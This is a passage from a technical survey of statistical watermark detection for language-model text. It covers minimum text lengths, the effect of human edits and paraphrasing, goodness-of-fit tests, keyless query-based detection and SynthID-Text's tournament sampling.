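The missed-detection rate falls quickly as texts become less predictable. If no text has a probability above κ, the rate is at most about (1 − α)^(1/κ), where α is the false-alarm rate. With α = 10⁻⁶ and one bit per token, so that κ = 2⁻ⁿ for n tokens, this bound is 35 percent for 20 tokens, 1.5 percent for 22 and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for 24.

In principle, a detector that has no information about the model needs only a few more tokens. Writing the text is difficult because the program has to find a reply on the random list. WaterMax has the same formula for whole texts, with the number of drafts in place of 1/κ, and would need millions of drafts. Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable watermark exists but do not construct one.

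### How long a text has to be

For tokens that are independent draws from one distribution with a low entropy h, Huang and colleagues calculate how many tokens a watermark needs for a false-alarm rate α and a missed-detection rate β. Up to constant factors and the size of the vocabulary, the number is

(ln(1/h)/h) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β)).

The guarantees for earlier watermarks required a number of tokens proportional to 1/h², where h is the entropy. If the entropy falls to a tenth of its value, those guarantees require a hundred times as many tokens, while the optimal number rises by little more than a factor of ten.

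For example, suppose the model picks its most likely token with probability 0.99 at every step and one alternative with probability 0.01. The most likely 200-token text then has a probability of 13 percent. Each text with one or two alternative tokens also has a probability above one in a million. At α = 10⁻⁶, the bound is as follows.

| Tokens | Lowest possible missed-detection rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 66% |
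| 500 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

About 250 tokens are enough for a power of one half. Aaronson's score needs about 10,000, because each watermarked token adds only 0.048 more to the expected score than an unmarked token does.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much text is needed in practice to detect a watermark, using Llama2-7B-chat and the public benchmark MarkMyWords. The table gives the average number of tokens needed at three temperatures, with α = 0.02.

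| Watermark | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Gumbel-max | 890 | 190 | 93 |
| Inverse-transform | not detected in most texts | 434 | 222 |
| Most powerful, model and prompt known | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

At temperature 1, the most powerful watermark needs about a sixth as many tokens as the Gumbel-max watermark. At 0.3, it needs only slightly fewer than the green-list watermark, which is not distortion-free, so the bound does not apply to it. At temperature 0, the model always gives the same reply to a given prompt, so no distortion-free watermark works. The comparison favours the most powerful watermark because it leaves out two advantages of the other detectors, which need neither the model nor the prompt and can tolerate some editing.

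### Fixing both error rates

Instead of bounding the distortion, a designer might fix both error rates and ask how much the text has to change. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors*, solve this problem for a detector that uses only the text, with no fresh randomness for each reply. The detector flags a fixed set of texts that has probability α under the unmarked model, and the watermarked model must produce texts from this set with probability 1 − β.

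The smallest change multiplies the probability of every flagged text by (1 − β)/α and that of every other text by β/(1 − α). The total variation distance is then 1 − α − β. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, flagged texts become 90 times as likely, the others about a tenth as likely, and the distance is 0.89. The same solution minimizes other measures of change, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where the minimum is

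(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α)),

or about 3.8 in this example.

This large change is compatible with distortion-free watermarks. With one fixed list of flagged texts, the model can no longer produce most of what it would otherwise write. A distortion-free watermark restricts the model just as much under each key, but the changes cancel when averaged over all keys. He, Xu and colleagues object that a real system derives its randomness from a fixed key, so the theory, which assumes ideal shared randomness, omits part of the loss in quality.

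Their own formulation limits false alarms only for texts that follow the model's distribution, so the writing of a person with an unusual style could be falsely flagged at a rate far above α.

A program can produce the optimal distribution without retraining the model. It generates complete texts until it accepts one, accepting any flagged text and accepting an unflagged one with a small fixed probability. This takes (1 − β)/α attempts on average, which is 90 in the example but 900,000 for α = 10⁻⁶. The researchers tested this method and a reinforcement-learning version on rows of survey data, but not on text. Both came close to the theoretical minimum distortion, while choosing the best of several drafts, as WaterMax does, caused more distortion than necessary.

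### Measured power on unedited text

Fernandez and colleagues measured how many unedited watermarked texts a detector finds at α = 10⁻⁵. They had Guanaco-7B answer 1,000 prompts with ten keys and used the exact p-values. They scored each pair of context window and token only once, which left about 150 scored tokens per text, or about 100 without a context window.

| Context window | Gumbel-max, temperature 0.8 | Gumbel-max, temperature 1.0 | Green-list, boost 2 | Green-list, boost 3 | Green-list, boost 4 |
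|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 42% | 16% | 58% | 70% |
| 1 token | 35% | 66% | 41% | 77% | 88% |
| 4 tokens | 43% | 71% | 44% | 76% | 88% |

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but changes the text more. With a window of four tokens, raising the boost from 2 to 4 reduced a measure of similarity to the unwatermarked answers from 0.62 to 0.57. For the Gumbel-max watermark, even a temperature of 1.1 brought the power to only 80 percent.

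Giboulot and Furon tested WaterMax at α = 10⁻⁶ on 296 pieces of creative writing of up to 256 tokens, generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 16 chunks and ten drafts per chunk, its power was close to 1 at every temperature they tried, with almost no measurable loss of quality. The Gumbel-max watermark reached high power only at high temperatures. The green-list watermark with a boost of 3 had much lower power than WaterMax and reduced quality more. WaterMax takes about ten times as much computation as generating ordinary text.

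These results show that practical detectors can come close to the minimum miss rate at a very low false-alarm rate, at least for stories, summaries and news articles, which a model can write in many ways. They provide little evidence about short factual answers, for which the minimum miss rate is high.

The more recent *TextSeal* reports stronger detection than Google's SynthID-Text on 400-token answers from Qwen3.5-27B, with equally diverse answers. Other recent measurements allow much higher false-alarm rates. *XMark* (2026), a watermark that carries a message, detects 94 percent of marked texts at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. A university could not use such a test, since it would flag one honest essay in ten.

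### Why measured power falls short

Some missed detections are unavoidable. In the tracing experiment by Fernandez and colleagues, which used the same model, texts ranged from 4 to 252 tokens. A reply of a few tokens often has a probability well above 10⁻⁵, so no distortion-free watermark could detect it reliably.

The detectors also discard evidence. Suppose half of a text's 150 tokens are certain and the other half are choices between two equally likely options. The text's probability is 2⁻⁷⁵, so the lower bound on missed detections is zero. At α = 10⁻⁵, Aaronson's score has to reach about 208. The certain tokens contribute 1 each on average, as in unmarked text, and the others contribute 1.5. The expected total is therefore only 187.5, and the power is about 6 percent.

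Skipping the certain tokens would raise the power to about 28 percent, and replaying the generation would detect every such text. TextSeal's entropy weights, which range from 0.1 to 1, are a compromise. TextSeal approximates the null distribution of the weighted score by a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance.

Nearly certain tokens are common in real text. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) examined replies from popular open-weight models and found that the most likely token had a probability above ½ in about 90 percent of the next-token distributions. The two watermarks in its title are designed for such distributions. In theory, gamma-distributed scores are optimal for the worst case, but HeavyWater uses lognormal scores because they led to more detections in practice.

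Developers also give up some detection power to make a model more pleasant to use. With a single key, the Gumbel-max watermark makes a model always give the same reply to the same prompt, and the model can get stuck in a loop when a context window repeats. TextSeal therefore switches at random between two keys. Its detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it averages the scores from both, and the score from the wrong key adds only noise.

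## Detecting watermarks in edited text

Most of the detection rates so far are for unedited text. But people often shorten, correct or rephrase a chatbot's answer before using it, which weakens the watermark. Edits lower a test's power but don't raise its false-alarm rate, because that rate applies only to text written without the key. A human-written essay still counts as such text after its author or an unwatermarked program revises it.

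### How far one change spreads

A token carries the watermark only if it and all h tokens in its context window are unchanged. Otherwise, its pivot has the same distribution as in unmarked text.

A token still carries the watermark if neither it nor the h tokens in the window before it have been changed. If an editor replaces each token independently with probability 0.3, the probability of this is 0.7^(h+1), which is 49 percent for a window of one token and 17 percent for a window of four. In a text of 150 tokens, about 73 tokens would still carry the watermark with the shorter window and about 25 with the longer one. Real edits often come in clusters, which do less damage. If someone rewrites a single passage of 45 tokens, 101 of the 150 tokens still carry the watermark even with a window of four.

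A text with 49 percent usable tokens has to be about 4 times as long as an unedited one to reach the same standardized score, and a text with 17 percent has to be about 35 times as long. At a given length, a sum or count rises above its usual value in proportion to the number of usable tokens, while its random variation stays about the same.

Fernandez and colleagues measured how editing affects the test's power at a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵. They took the watermarked answers from their test on unedited text and randomly replaced tokens with probability 0.3, to imitate the use of synonyms. The table shows the power before and after these replacements.

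| Context window | Gumbel-max, temperature 1.0 | Green-list, boost 3 | Green-list, boost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% → 9% | 58% → 20% | 70% → 39% |
| 1 token | 66% → 20% | 77% → 30% | 88% → 58% |
| 4 tokens | 71% → 6% | 76% → 3% | 88% → 14% |

With the strongest boost, windows of one and four tokens give the same power on unedited text, but after the replacements the one-token window detects four times as many texts. Using no window keeps the most tokens usable but gives lower power than a one-token window. Texts generated without a window contain more repetition, which leaves fewer tokens to score.

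### Edited text as a mixture

Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, describe edited text with one additional number, the share ε of tokens that still carry the watermark. For the Gumbel-max watermark, a token's pivot U then satisfies

P(U ≤ r) = (1 − ε) r + ε Σ Pₜ(w) r^(1/Pₜ(w)).

The first part is the uniform distribution of unmarked text, and the second is the distribution of unedited watermarked text. The null hypothesis is the same as before.

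Suppose an unknown share ε of the tokens in an edited text still carries the watermark. If f(U) is the likelihood ratio for an untouched token, the ratio for each token in the edited text is 1 − ε + ε f(U). The likelihood ratio for LSB matching, a method of hiding messages in images, has the same form because only an unknown share of the pixels has changed. Each token multiplies the likelihood ratio of the whole text by at least 1 − ε, so a single edit can no longer rule out the watermark. But computing this ratio requires ε and the next-token distributions, and the tester usually knows neither.

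Ye (2026), in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, shows that this model overestimates U for words replaced in place. If the context window is intact, the detector recomputes the same pseudorandom numbers that were used to select the original token. The new token was not selected with those numbers, so its U tends to be lower than in unmarked text.

When the model chooses between two equally likely words, the chosen word adds 1.5 to Aaronson's score on average, compared with 1 for a token in unmarked text. If an editor swaps in the other word, it adds only 0.5 on average, so the swap lowers the score by twice as much as substituting a token from unmarked text would. A replacement to which the model gave a very low probability scores almost like a token in unmarked text, so the mixture model fits random replacements better than natural synonyms. With green lists, a replacement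 can be either more or less likely to be green than a token in unmarked text.

### The truncated goodness-of-fit test

Li and colleagues propose a test that needs neither ε nor the model's probabilities. It compares the whole distribution of the pivots with the uniform distribution:

1. For each token, the detector computes 1 − U, which is the token's own p-value.
2. For every cut-off r, it finds the share F(r) of tokens with a p-value of at most r. In unmarked text this share should be about r.
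3. It measures how far F(r) exceeds r and uses the largest excess as the score.

There are several ways to measure the excess. In one version, the score for a text of T tokens is the largest value of

T (F(r) − r)² / (2r(1 − r)),

which is half the square of the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. For example, if 20 of 200 tokens have p-values of 0.05 or less, compared with 10 expected, the excess is 3.2 standard deviations and this cut-off gives a value of 5.3.

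The test is called truncated because it ignores cut-offs where small p-values are too rare and leaves out the very smallest p-values. If it included the very smallest, one extremely small p-value could decide the result. In unmarked text, the score would then exceed a large number z with probability at least 1/(2z), so a false-alarm rate of one in a million would require a threshold of at least 500,000.

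As with Lattimore's test, the tester finds the threshold by simulation, which takes into account that the test searches many cut-offs.

### When the test works and sums fail

Suppose that at every step the model gives one token probability 1 − Δ and another probability Δ. When the program picks the unlikely token, its p-value is usually not much larger than Δ. Unmarked text has an average of TΔ p-values below Δ, with a standard deviation of about √(TΔ). The watermark adds a number of these small p-values proportional to εTΔ, so counting them works if ε²TΔ is large.

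By the same reasoning as in the comparison with Lattimore's test, a sum such as Aaronson's score requires ε²TΔ² to be large, up to logarithmic factors. This is a much stricter condition when Δ is small.

Li and colleagues analyze texts in which ε shrinks like T^(−p) and Δ like T^(−q) as T grows. If q + 2p < 1, both error rates of the truncated test tend to zero. If q + 2p > 1, no test based on the pivots does better than guessing. For tests that sum scores, both error rates tend to zero only if q + p < ½, at least for nearly all increasing score functions that do not depend on ε or Δ.

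The next table shows the gap for p = 0.1 and q = 0.5. It gives the average number of standard deviations by which each score exceeds its value in unmarked text.

| Tokens | ε | Δ | Count of p-values below Δ | Aaronson's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The advantage comes more from predictable text than from the edits. If Δ stays constant (q = 0), both conditions reduce to p < ½. When p > ½, fewer than about √T tokens carry the watermark and no test can detect it, much as in the square root law for messages hidden in pictures.

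A second theorem shows that when ε and Δ stay fixed as texts get longer, no test has a worst-case missed-detection rate that falls faster than that of the truncated test, which does not require the values of ε or Δ. The minimax score from the group's earlier paper is optimal only when the text is unedited and Δ is correct. Edits weaken even the best test. For Δ = ½, if half the tokens lose the watermark, the rate R at which missed detections decline falls from 0.307 to 0.045 per token, so a text needs almost seven times as many tokens for the same missed-detection rate. The proof covers versions of the test that keep all the p-values, but the experiments used other versions.

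In those experiments, the language model OPT-1.3B continued 1,000 news texts, and the false-alarm rate was 0.01. At a temperature of 0.1, the best version of the truncated test missed about 30 percent of unedited 400-token texts, while the sums missed about 60 percent. At a temperature of 0.7, Aaronson's score was about two percentage points better on edited text. For recited poems, the truncated test still found the watermark when up to 39.5 percent of tokens, on average, were replaced at random, compared with 38.0 percent for Aaronson's score.

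### Eight tests compared

*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* compares eight tests of whether numbers follow a given distribution, including the truncated test. It applies them to the Gumbel-max, inverse-transform and SynthID watermarks in text from OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1-8B. It leaves out the green-list watermark because that watermark's pivot has only two values, so all the tests would amount to counting green tokens.

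On 1,000 human-written texts of 400 tokens, the false-alarm rates ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 percent for a nominal rate of 1 percent, about what chance would produce. The researchers also checked rates down to 10⁻⁵ on 100,000 human texts after removing repeats and found good agreement, but at the lowest rate a sample of this size should contain only one false alarm.

The next table shows the share of unedited watermarked texts that each of four detectors missed at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a temperature of 0.3, averaged over the three models. The Anderson-Darling test compares the observed and expected cumulative distributions and gives extra weight to both ends. The chi-squared test divides the range into equal bins and compares the number of tokens in each with the expected number.

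| Watermark and length | Best sum | Truncated | Anderson-Darling | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, 200 tokens | 18.5% | 21.0% | 15.5% | 18.5% |
| Gumbel-max, 400 tokens | 15.1% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Inverse-transform, 200 tokens | 38.7% | 51.0% | 33.6% | 21.8% |
| Inverse-transform, 400 tokens | 27.1% | 12.1% | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| SynthID, 200 tokens | 58.8% | 61.6% | 53.5% | 36.4% |
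| SynthID, 400 tokens | 44.4% | 25.0% | 24.5% | 10.4% |

At a temperature of 0.7, all four missed less than 3 percent of the 400-token texts. With the false-alarm rate lowered to 10⁻⁵, the chi-squared test still missed fewer texts than the best sum for each watermark. The truncated test, which Li and colleagues designed for Gumbel-max, missed 17 to 18 percent of texts with the other two watermarks.

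The advantage largely disappeared after ordinary edits. At a temperature of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, with a fifth of the words deleted, the best sum missed 0.5, 1.6 and 6.0 percent of texts with the three watermarks, respectively. The Anderson-Darling test missed 0.7, 1.7 and 6.1 percent, and the chi-squared test missed 1.9, 14.5 and 12.6 percent. Replacing a fifth of the words with synonyms gave similar results, so the test that did best on predictable text was a poor choice for edited text.

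Goodness-of-fit tests did much better than sum-based tests against a simulated editor who has the secret key and alters the tokens with the strongest signal. With half the SynthID tokens altered this way, the best sum-based test missed 94.5 percent of watermarked texts, while the chi-squared test missed only 0.9 percent. Removing the highest pivots lowers the sum but leaves too many low pivots, which a goodness-of-fit test can detect because it responds to any departure from the expected distribution.

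### The advantage and danger of repeated text

The large gains at low temperature come from repetition in the text, not from the watermark. Models repeat themselves more when their output is predictable, and each repeated phrase produces the same pivots again. These repeats create sudden steps in the distribution of pivots, which a goodness-of-fit test detects. When the researchers removed the repeated pivots from texts of 200 tokens, these tests performed only about as well as the sums.

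One of the human-written texts in the comparison, a basketball report, contains the phrase "during the second half" 15 times. The researchers warn that such repetitive text can cause a false alarm.

In the earlier example of a 100-token text with 20 list hyphens, all 20 hyphens have the same U and fall into the same bin. With ten bins, that bin contains about 28 tokens instead of 10. A chi-squared test at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 percent then flags the text about 99 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the green-token count, because the repetition triggers the chi-squared test under almost any key, not only one that makes the hyphen green.

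To keep its false-alarm rate, a detector must discard repeats and lose the extra power they provide, but the researchers expect heavy repetition to become rare in stronger models. They also consider goodness-of-fit tests insufficient on their own for legal proceedings that require an exact guarantee, because the tests' thresholds come from simulations or approximations.

### Paraphrased text

Paraphrasing a text with a language model can change most of the text's tokens at once. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests the effect of paraphrasing on a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A model from another family paraphrased both watermarked and unmarked texts. Power fell to 34.9 percent for OLMoE and 57.0 percent for DeepSeek, but the detector flagged at most 1.1 percent of the paraphrased unmarked texts.

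*Detecting Is Not Counting* (2026) reports a similar check for two methods that search documents for watermarked passages. The researchers fixed the data, instructions and statistics in advance. A small model that did not have the watermark key then paraphrased sentences in 200 documents. Neither method reported a false passage. In more than 180 of the documents, however, nobody could determine exactly how many tokens the paraphrase had kept, because the old and new wording no longer lined up. The share ε is hard to measure in such text, even with the original. Methods that locate the surviving tokens, such as those in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, face the same difficulty.

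Ye instead assumes a minimum for ε and calculates the lowest possible power. For example, suppose at least 30 percent of 200 tokens keep the watermark, none are replaced in place, and the model never gives a token a probability above 0.8. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the power is then at least 43 percent for the Gumbel-max watermark and 37 percent for a green-list watermark with γ = ½ and a boost of 2. The power fell below Ye's bound for green-list texts paraphrased by a language model, so its assumptions do not cover every kind of rewriting.

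A limit on the amount of editing also helps to estimate what share of a large collection came from a watermarked model. In one of Ye's tests, with a true share of 20 percent, the method gave a range of about 14 to 38 percent. Without that limit, the upper end would be 100 percent, because the detector cannot distinguish a thoroughly rewritten text from an unmarked one.

Some newer watermarks survive paraphrasing better than earlier ones. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen and colleagues had AI agents based on GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 and Gemini-3.8 Flash design more than 50 distortion-free watermarks. They measured power at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on replies of 200 to 300 tokens, before and after word deletion, synonym substitution, translation into another language and back, and paraphrasing. One of the new designs, ConcordMark, had better detectability, robustness and text quality than all the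 earlier watermarks they tested.

Such comparisons are fair only if the detectors have the same false-alarm rate. The tested versions of the Gumbel-max watermark and SynthID had too many keys with excessive false alarms, which slightly inflated their measured robustness. The watermarks designed by GPT-6 Astra have a proven limit on the share of such keys, but guaranteeing that limit considerably reduces their power. Relaxing their thresholds until they barely passed the experimental check raised the power of the best ones on paraphrased text by 13 to 15 percentage points.

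## Tests without the key and thresholds learned from sample text

Someone without the secret key has to rely on the statistics of the text itself to detect a watermark. A company that has the key can also depend on these statistics if it sets its threshold by scoring sample texts, as Google did when it evaluated its watermark SynthID-Text.

### A limit on every test without the key

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the search for a hidden message as a hypothesis test between two distributions. Let C(x) be the probability of the text x if it is unmarked and S(x) its probability if it is marked, averaged over all keys. Cachin measures the difference between them by the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence,

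K = Σ C(x) ln(C(x)/S(x)), summed over all texts x.

K is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A test reduces each text to a yes or a no, and no such reduction can increase the divergence. Unmarked texts receive a yes with probability α and marked texts with a probability equal to the power, so every test satisfies

α ln(α/power) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − power)) ≤ K.

For a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, this gives the following limits.

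| Divergence K | Highest possible power at α = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 1 | 65% |

The limit applies even to a tester who knows both distributions completely. If K is zero, the power equals the false-alarm rate α, so the test does no better than flagging texts at random.

Senders who hide messages in text can reach this ideal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists four methods that hide a message in a language model's output without changing the model's distribution at any step. This is possible because a language model supplies the probability of every token. A sender can't do the same with photographs, because nobody knows their exact distribution.

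A distortion-free watermark also has K = 0, so a single text contains no information about the watermark. A reader may still suspect that a language model wrote the text, but would have the same grounds for suspicion without the watermark.

This holds only if the watermark preserves the probability of the whole text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SynthID-Text, distinguishes this from the weaker property of preserving the probabilities of each token. The basic Gumbel-max watermark has only the weaker property. If the same context window occurs twice in a text and the model chooses between the same two equally likely words each time, an unwatermarked model repeats its choice half the time, but the watermarked one always does. SynthID-Text avoids this trace by turning the watermark off when a context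 window recurs within a reply.

Several replies generated with the same key can also reveal a watermark that a single reply would not. For example, a model with a single-key Gumbel-max watermark always gives the same reply to a given prompt. To prevent this, the program can store the context windows from earlier replies as well, but then it watermarks fewer tokens.

### The trace of a green list

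The green-list watermark changes the model's distribution even when averaged over keys. Suppose a model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, half the vocabulary is green, and the boost triples the odds of a green word. If both words have the same colour, their probabilities don't change. If only the likelier word is green, its probability rises to 0.964, and if only the less likely word is green, the likelier word's probability falls to 0.75. The average over all colourings is 0.879, so the watermark makes the model choose the less likely word slightly more often.

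For 200 independent choices of this kind, K is about 0.45, and Cachin's bound limits the power to 40 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best test counts the unlikely words and detects only about a tenth of the marked texts.

If the two words are equally likely, their average probabilities stay at ½ by symmetry. A test without the key therefore gets no evidence from these choices, although they help the key holder most.

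To use the trace, a tester has to know that the unmarked probability was 0.9 and not 0.879. This probability depends on the prompt, which the tester rarely has, and on the model's settings. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.11 would have the same effect on the two words as the watermark, so a tester who sees only the text can't tell which of the two caused it.

### Querying the model

If the suspected model is available to the public, a tester can ask it questions and compare its answers. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes three such tests, one for each of three families of watermarks. The tester needs only the model's written answers, not its probabilities. The null hypothesis is that the model does not use that kind of watermark, so these tests cannot determine whether a particular essay came from the model.

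To detect a green-list watermark, the tester asks the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence starts with a phrase such as "I bought", followed by one digit repeated often enough to fill the watermark's context window. The digit alone then determines which fruits are green. If "apples" is green after a row of sevens, the watermarked model will choose it more often after every opening phrase.

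The researchers collected 100 answers for each combination of ten beginnings and nine digits. They estimated the log-odds of one fruit in each of the 90 combinations and flagged unusually high or low values. Their score measures how strongly the flags cluster on particular digits. To obtain a p-value, they shuffled the 90 estimates 10,000 times and counted how often the score was at least as high as the original.

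Shuffling assumes that the estimates are interchangeable if there is no watermark. A model that chooses apples more often after the digit 7, even without a watermark, would break this assumption and could cause a false alarm. In Zhang and Zhao's terms, this is a quasi-randomization test, because no random key or random assignment justifies the shuffling.

**A fixed key sequence.** Some distortion-free watermarks take their pseudorandom values from one long sequence and start each reply at a random place in it. With a sequence of n values, the model can give at most n distinct replies to a given prompt. The tester sends the same prompt 1,000 times and counts the distinct replies. A model with a sequence of 256 values should give about 251, and one with 2,048 values about 791.

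The test assumes that an unwatermarked model would give 1,000 different replies. This is reasonable for a prompt that begins a story, if the replies are long enough. On several open models, the number of duplicates fell exponentially with reply length, and there would have been none in replies slightly longer than 200 tokens, even at a temperature of 0.4.

**Watermarks with a cache.** Other watermarks keep a cache of the context windows they have used and turn off when one recurs. To detect one, the tester asks the model to repeat an unusual string of characters and then choose between two fruits. After the first query, the string is in the cache, so further answers follow the model's unwatermarked probabilities. The tester collects 75 of these answers and another 75 with the cache cleared before each query. If the model uses such a watermark, the proportions of the two fruits will usually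 differ between the groups.

Fisher's exact test compares the two groups. It controls the false-alarm rate whatever the model's preference between the fruits, as long as the answers are independent and the preference stays the same. The tester therefore doesn't need to know the model's probabilities, as a tester with a single text would.

### How well the queries work

The researchers tried the tests on seven open models, with and without watermarks. The table shows the tests' power for four of the models at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The green-list watermark had a boost of 2 and γ = 0.25. The watermark with a cache was DiPmark, a distortion-free variant of the green-list watermark.

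| Watermark | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama2-70B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 100% | 77% | 100% | 0% |
| Sequence of 2,048 values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DiPmark with a cache | 80% | 12% | 44% | 92% |

A low p-value is therefore more informative than a high one. The green-list test missed this watermark on Qwen2-7B in every run, although it detected most other versions on the same model. The cache test needs more than 150 answers for reliable results at 1 percent. More queries are affordable, since the researchers estimated that a run costs $2.43 for the green-list test, $0.28 for the sequence test and $0.10 for the cache test at GPT-4o's November 2024 prices.

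On models without watermarks, the cache test at a nominal rate of 5 percent had a false-alarm rate of 1 to 7 percent in most settings and 10 percent in one. Each setting had 100 repetitions, so chance can explain these differences. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the model behaves, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't promise every model meets them.

None of the three tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, with p-values between 0.135 and 0.998. The models could still have used a watermark that the tests missed. All three models are now several generations old.

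SynthID-Text is distortion-free, but it favours certain tokens after each context window, as a green list does. When the researchers added it to the open model Gemma-7B, the green-list test detected it with a median p-value of 0.000, as long as the repeated digits filled the context window exactly. The same test found no watermark in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which is consistent with Google's statement at the time that it was watermarking the web and app versions. The researchers did not test those versions because that required entering thousands of queries by hand.

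A company can try to hide its watermark from these tests by switching it off some of the time. Most of the tests still detected a watermark that was off for every second query, but switching it off at random for 5 percent of tokens defeated the test for a sequence of 2,048 values. A Gumbel-max watermark that is active only after unpredictable text was harder to find by querying, but also harder to detect with the key.

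### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text has a secret key, and its detector can use the key in several ways. Some of these have a null distribution that the tester can calculate, while Google's preferred one gets its threshold from sample texts. The watermark chooses each token by a knockout tournament with m layers:

1. The program hashes the key and the last four tokens. From the result it computes m pseudorandom bits for every token in the vocabulary, one for each layer, called g-values.
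2. It draws 2^m candidates from the next-token distribution. The same token can appear several times.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher g-value for the first layer wins, and a coin toss decides ties.
4. The winners meet in the next layer, which uses the next g-value, until one token remains.

Three layers require eight candidates. Google usually uses 30 layers, which would require more than a billion candidates, but the program can instead calculate how each layer changes the probabilities. If tokens with a g-value of 1 have a total probability of G, the layer multiplies each of their probabilities by 2 − G and every other token's probability by 1 − G.

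For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first has a g-value of 1. The layer changes the probabilities to 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04. The factor that multiplies each token's probability averages 1 over all keys, so the tournament is distortion-free for each token.

Let c be the sum of the squared token probabilities, which is the chance that two random candidates are the same token. The winner of a match has a g-value of 1 with average probability (3 − c)/4, compared with ½ in unmarked text. In the example, c starts at 0.46, so this probability is 0.635 in the first layer. Each layer reduces the model's remaining uncertainty, so c rises to 0.72 after the first layer and the probability falls to 0.57 in the second.

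*More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline occurs in all existing distortion-free watermarks built from several layers. It proposes making each layer weaker, so that more uncertainty remains for later layers. In its experiments, this improved both detection and robustness.

### Which scores have a known null distribution

The simplest detector for SynthID-Text takes the mean of all g-values in the text. In unmarked text, each g-value is a pivot and behaves like a fair coin toss. After the detector has removed repeats, the number of ones in a text of T tokens follows a binomial distribution with mT draws and probability ½. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, give the corresponding threshold for the mean as

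½ + Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/(2√(mT)).

For 200 tokens, 30 layers and α = 10⁻⁶, the detector declares a watermark if at least about 53.1 percent of the 6,000 g-values are ones. The tester needs no sample texts to find this threshold.

A weighted mean gives more weight to the early layers, where the watermark is strongest. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* explains that this increases the test's power at a fixed false-alarm rate. The weights do not depend on the text, so the tester can again calculate the mean and variance of the score in unmarked text.

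Google's experiments mostly used a third, Bayesian score, which estimates the probability that the text is watermarked. Computing it requires the probability of the observed g-values under both hypotheses. In unmarked text, this is ½ for each g-value. In marked text, the winner of a match has a g-value of 1 with probability ¾ if the two competitors were different tokens, and ½ if they were the same token. The text doesn't show the losing candidates, so the detector learns from sample texts how likely the competitors were to differ, given the g-values in earlier layers.

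The Bayesian score combines an estimate of the likelihood ratio with an assumption about how common watermarked texts are. That assumption shifts the log-odds of every text by the same amount, so it does not affect their ranking. If the estimate were perfect, the score would be the most powerful one based on the g-values, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

*TextSeal*, a paper from Meta, gives several reasons for not using the Bayesian detector. A score of 0.99 does not mean the test has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and the scores are not p-values, so a tester cannot correct them for searching many passages. The researchers also found that the detector was much less accurate on text unlike its training data, and they could not reproduce Google's results from the published description.

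Their objection about false alarms concerns how Google sets the threshold more than the score itself. If the trained score uses only the g-values, a tester could fix its parameters, feed it random coin tosses instead of real g-values, and read the threshold from the resulting distribution. This is the same idea as testing with fresh keys. Simulating a million texts is far easier than obtaining a million real ones, and with a threshold set this way, a poorly trained score would lose power without raising the average false-alarm rate over keys.

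### Results at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent

Dathathri and colleagues instead set the threshold by experiment. They scored human-written answers to 10,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that need explanatory answers, and chose the threshold that 1 percent of the scores exceeded. They mention that versions of the mean scores provide p-values with a theoretical guarantee, but they did not use them to set the threshold.

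At this threshold, the detector found about 85 percent of 400-token answers watermarked with SynthID-Text, compared with 73 percent for the Gumbel-max watermark, according to Omidi and colleagues. The answers came from Gemma 7B at a temperature of 0.7. SynthID-Text's advantage was larger at lower temperatures and smaller at higher ones.

*TextSeal* reports the opposite ranking, but it tested SynthID-Text with the weighted mean and compared it with Meta's own extension of Gumbel-max. The two comparisons used different detectors and different models.

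Dathathri and colleagues also let their detector decline to judge uncertain texts. This allowed it to detect 95 percent of the watermarked texts it judged, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Such a detector is useful if a teacher can accept "unknown" as an answer, but the 95 percent excludes the uncertain texts.

### How many layers help

Omidi and colleagues analysed how the number of layers affects power. With the mean score, power rises as the number of layers grows, then falls and eventually approaches α. With the Bayesian score, power never falls, but at some point more layers stop helping.

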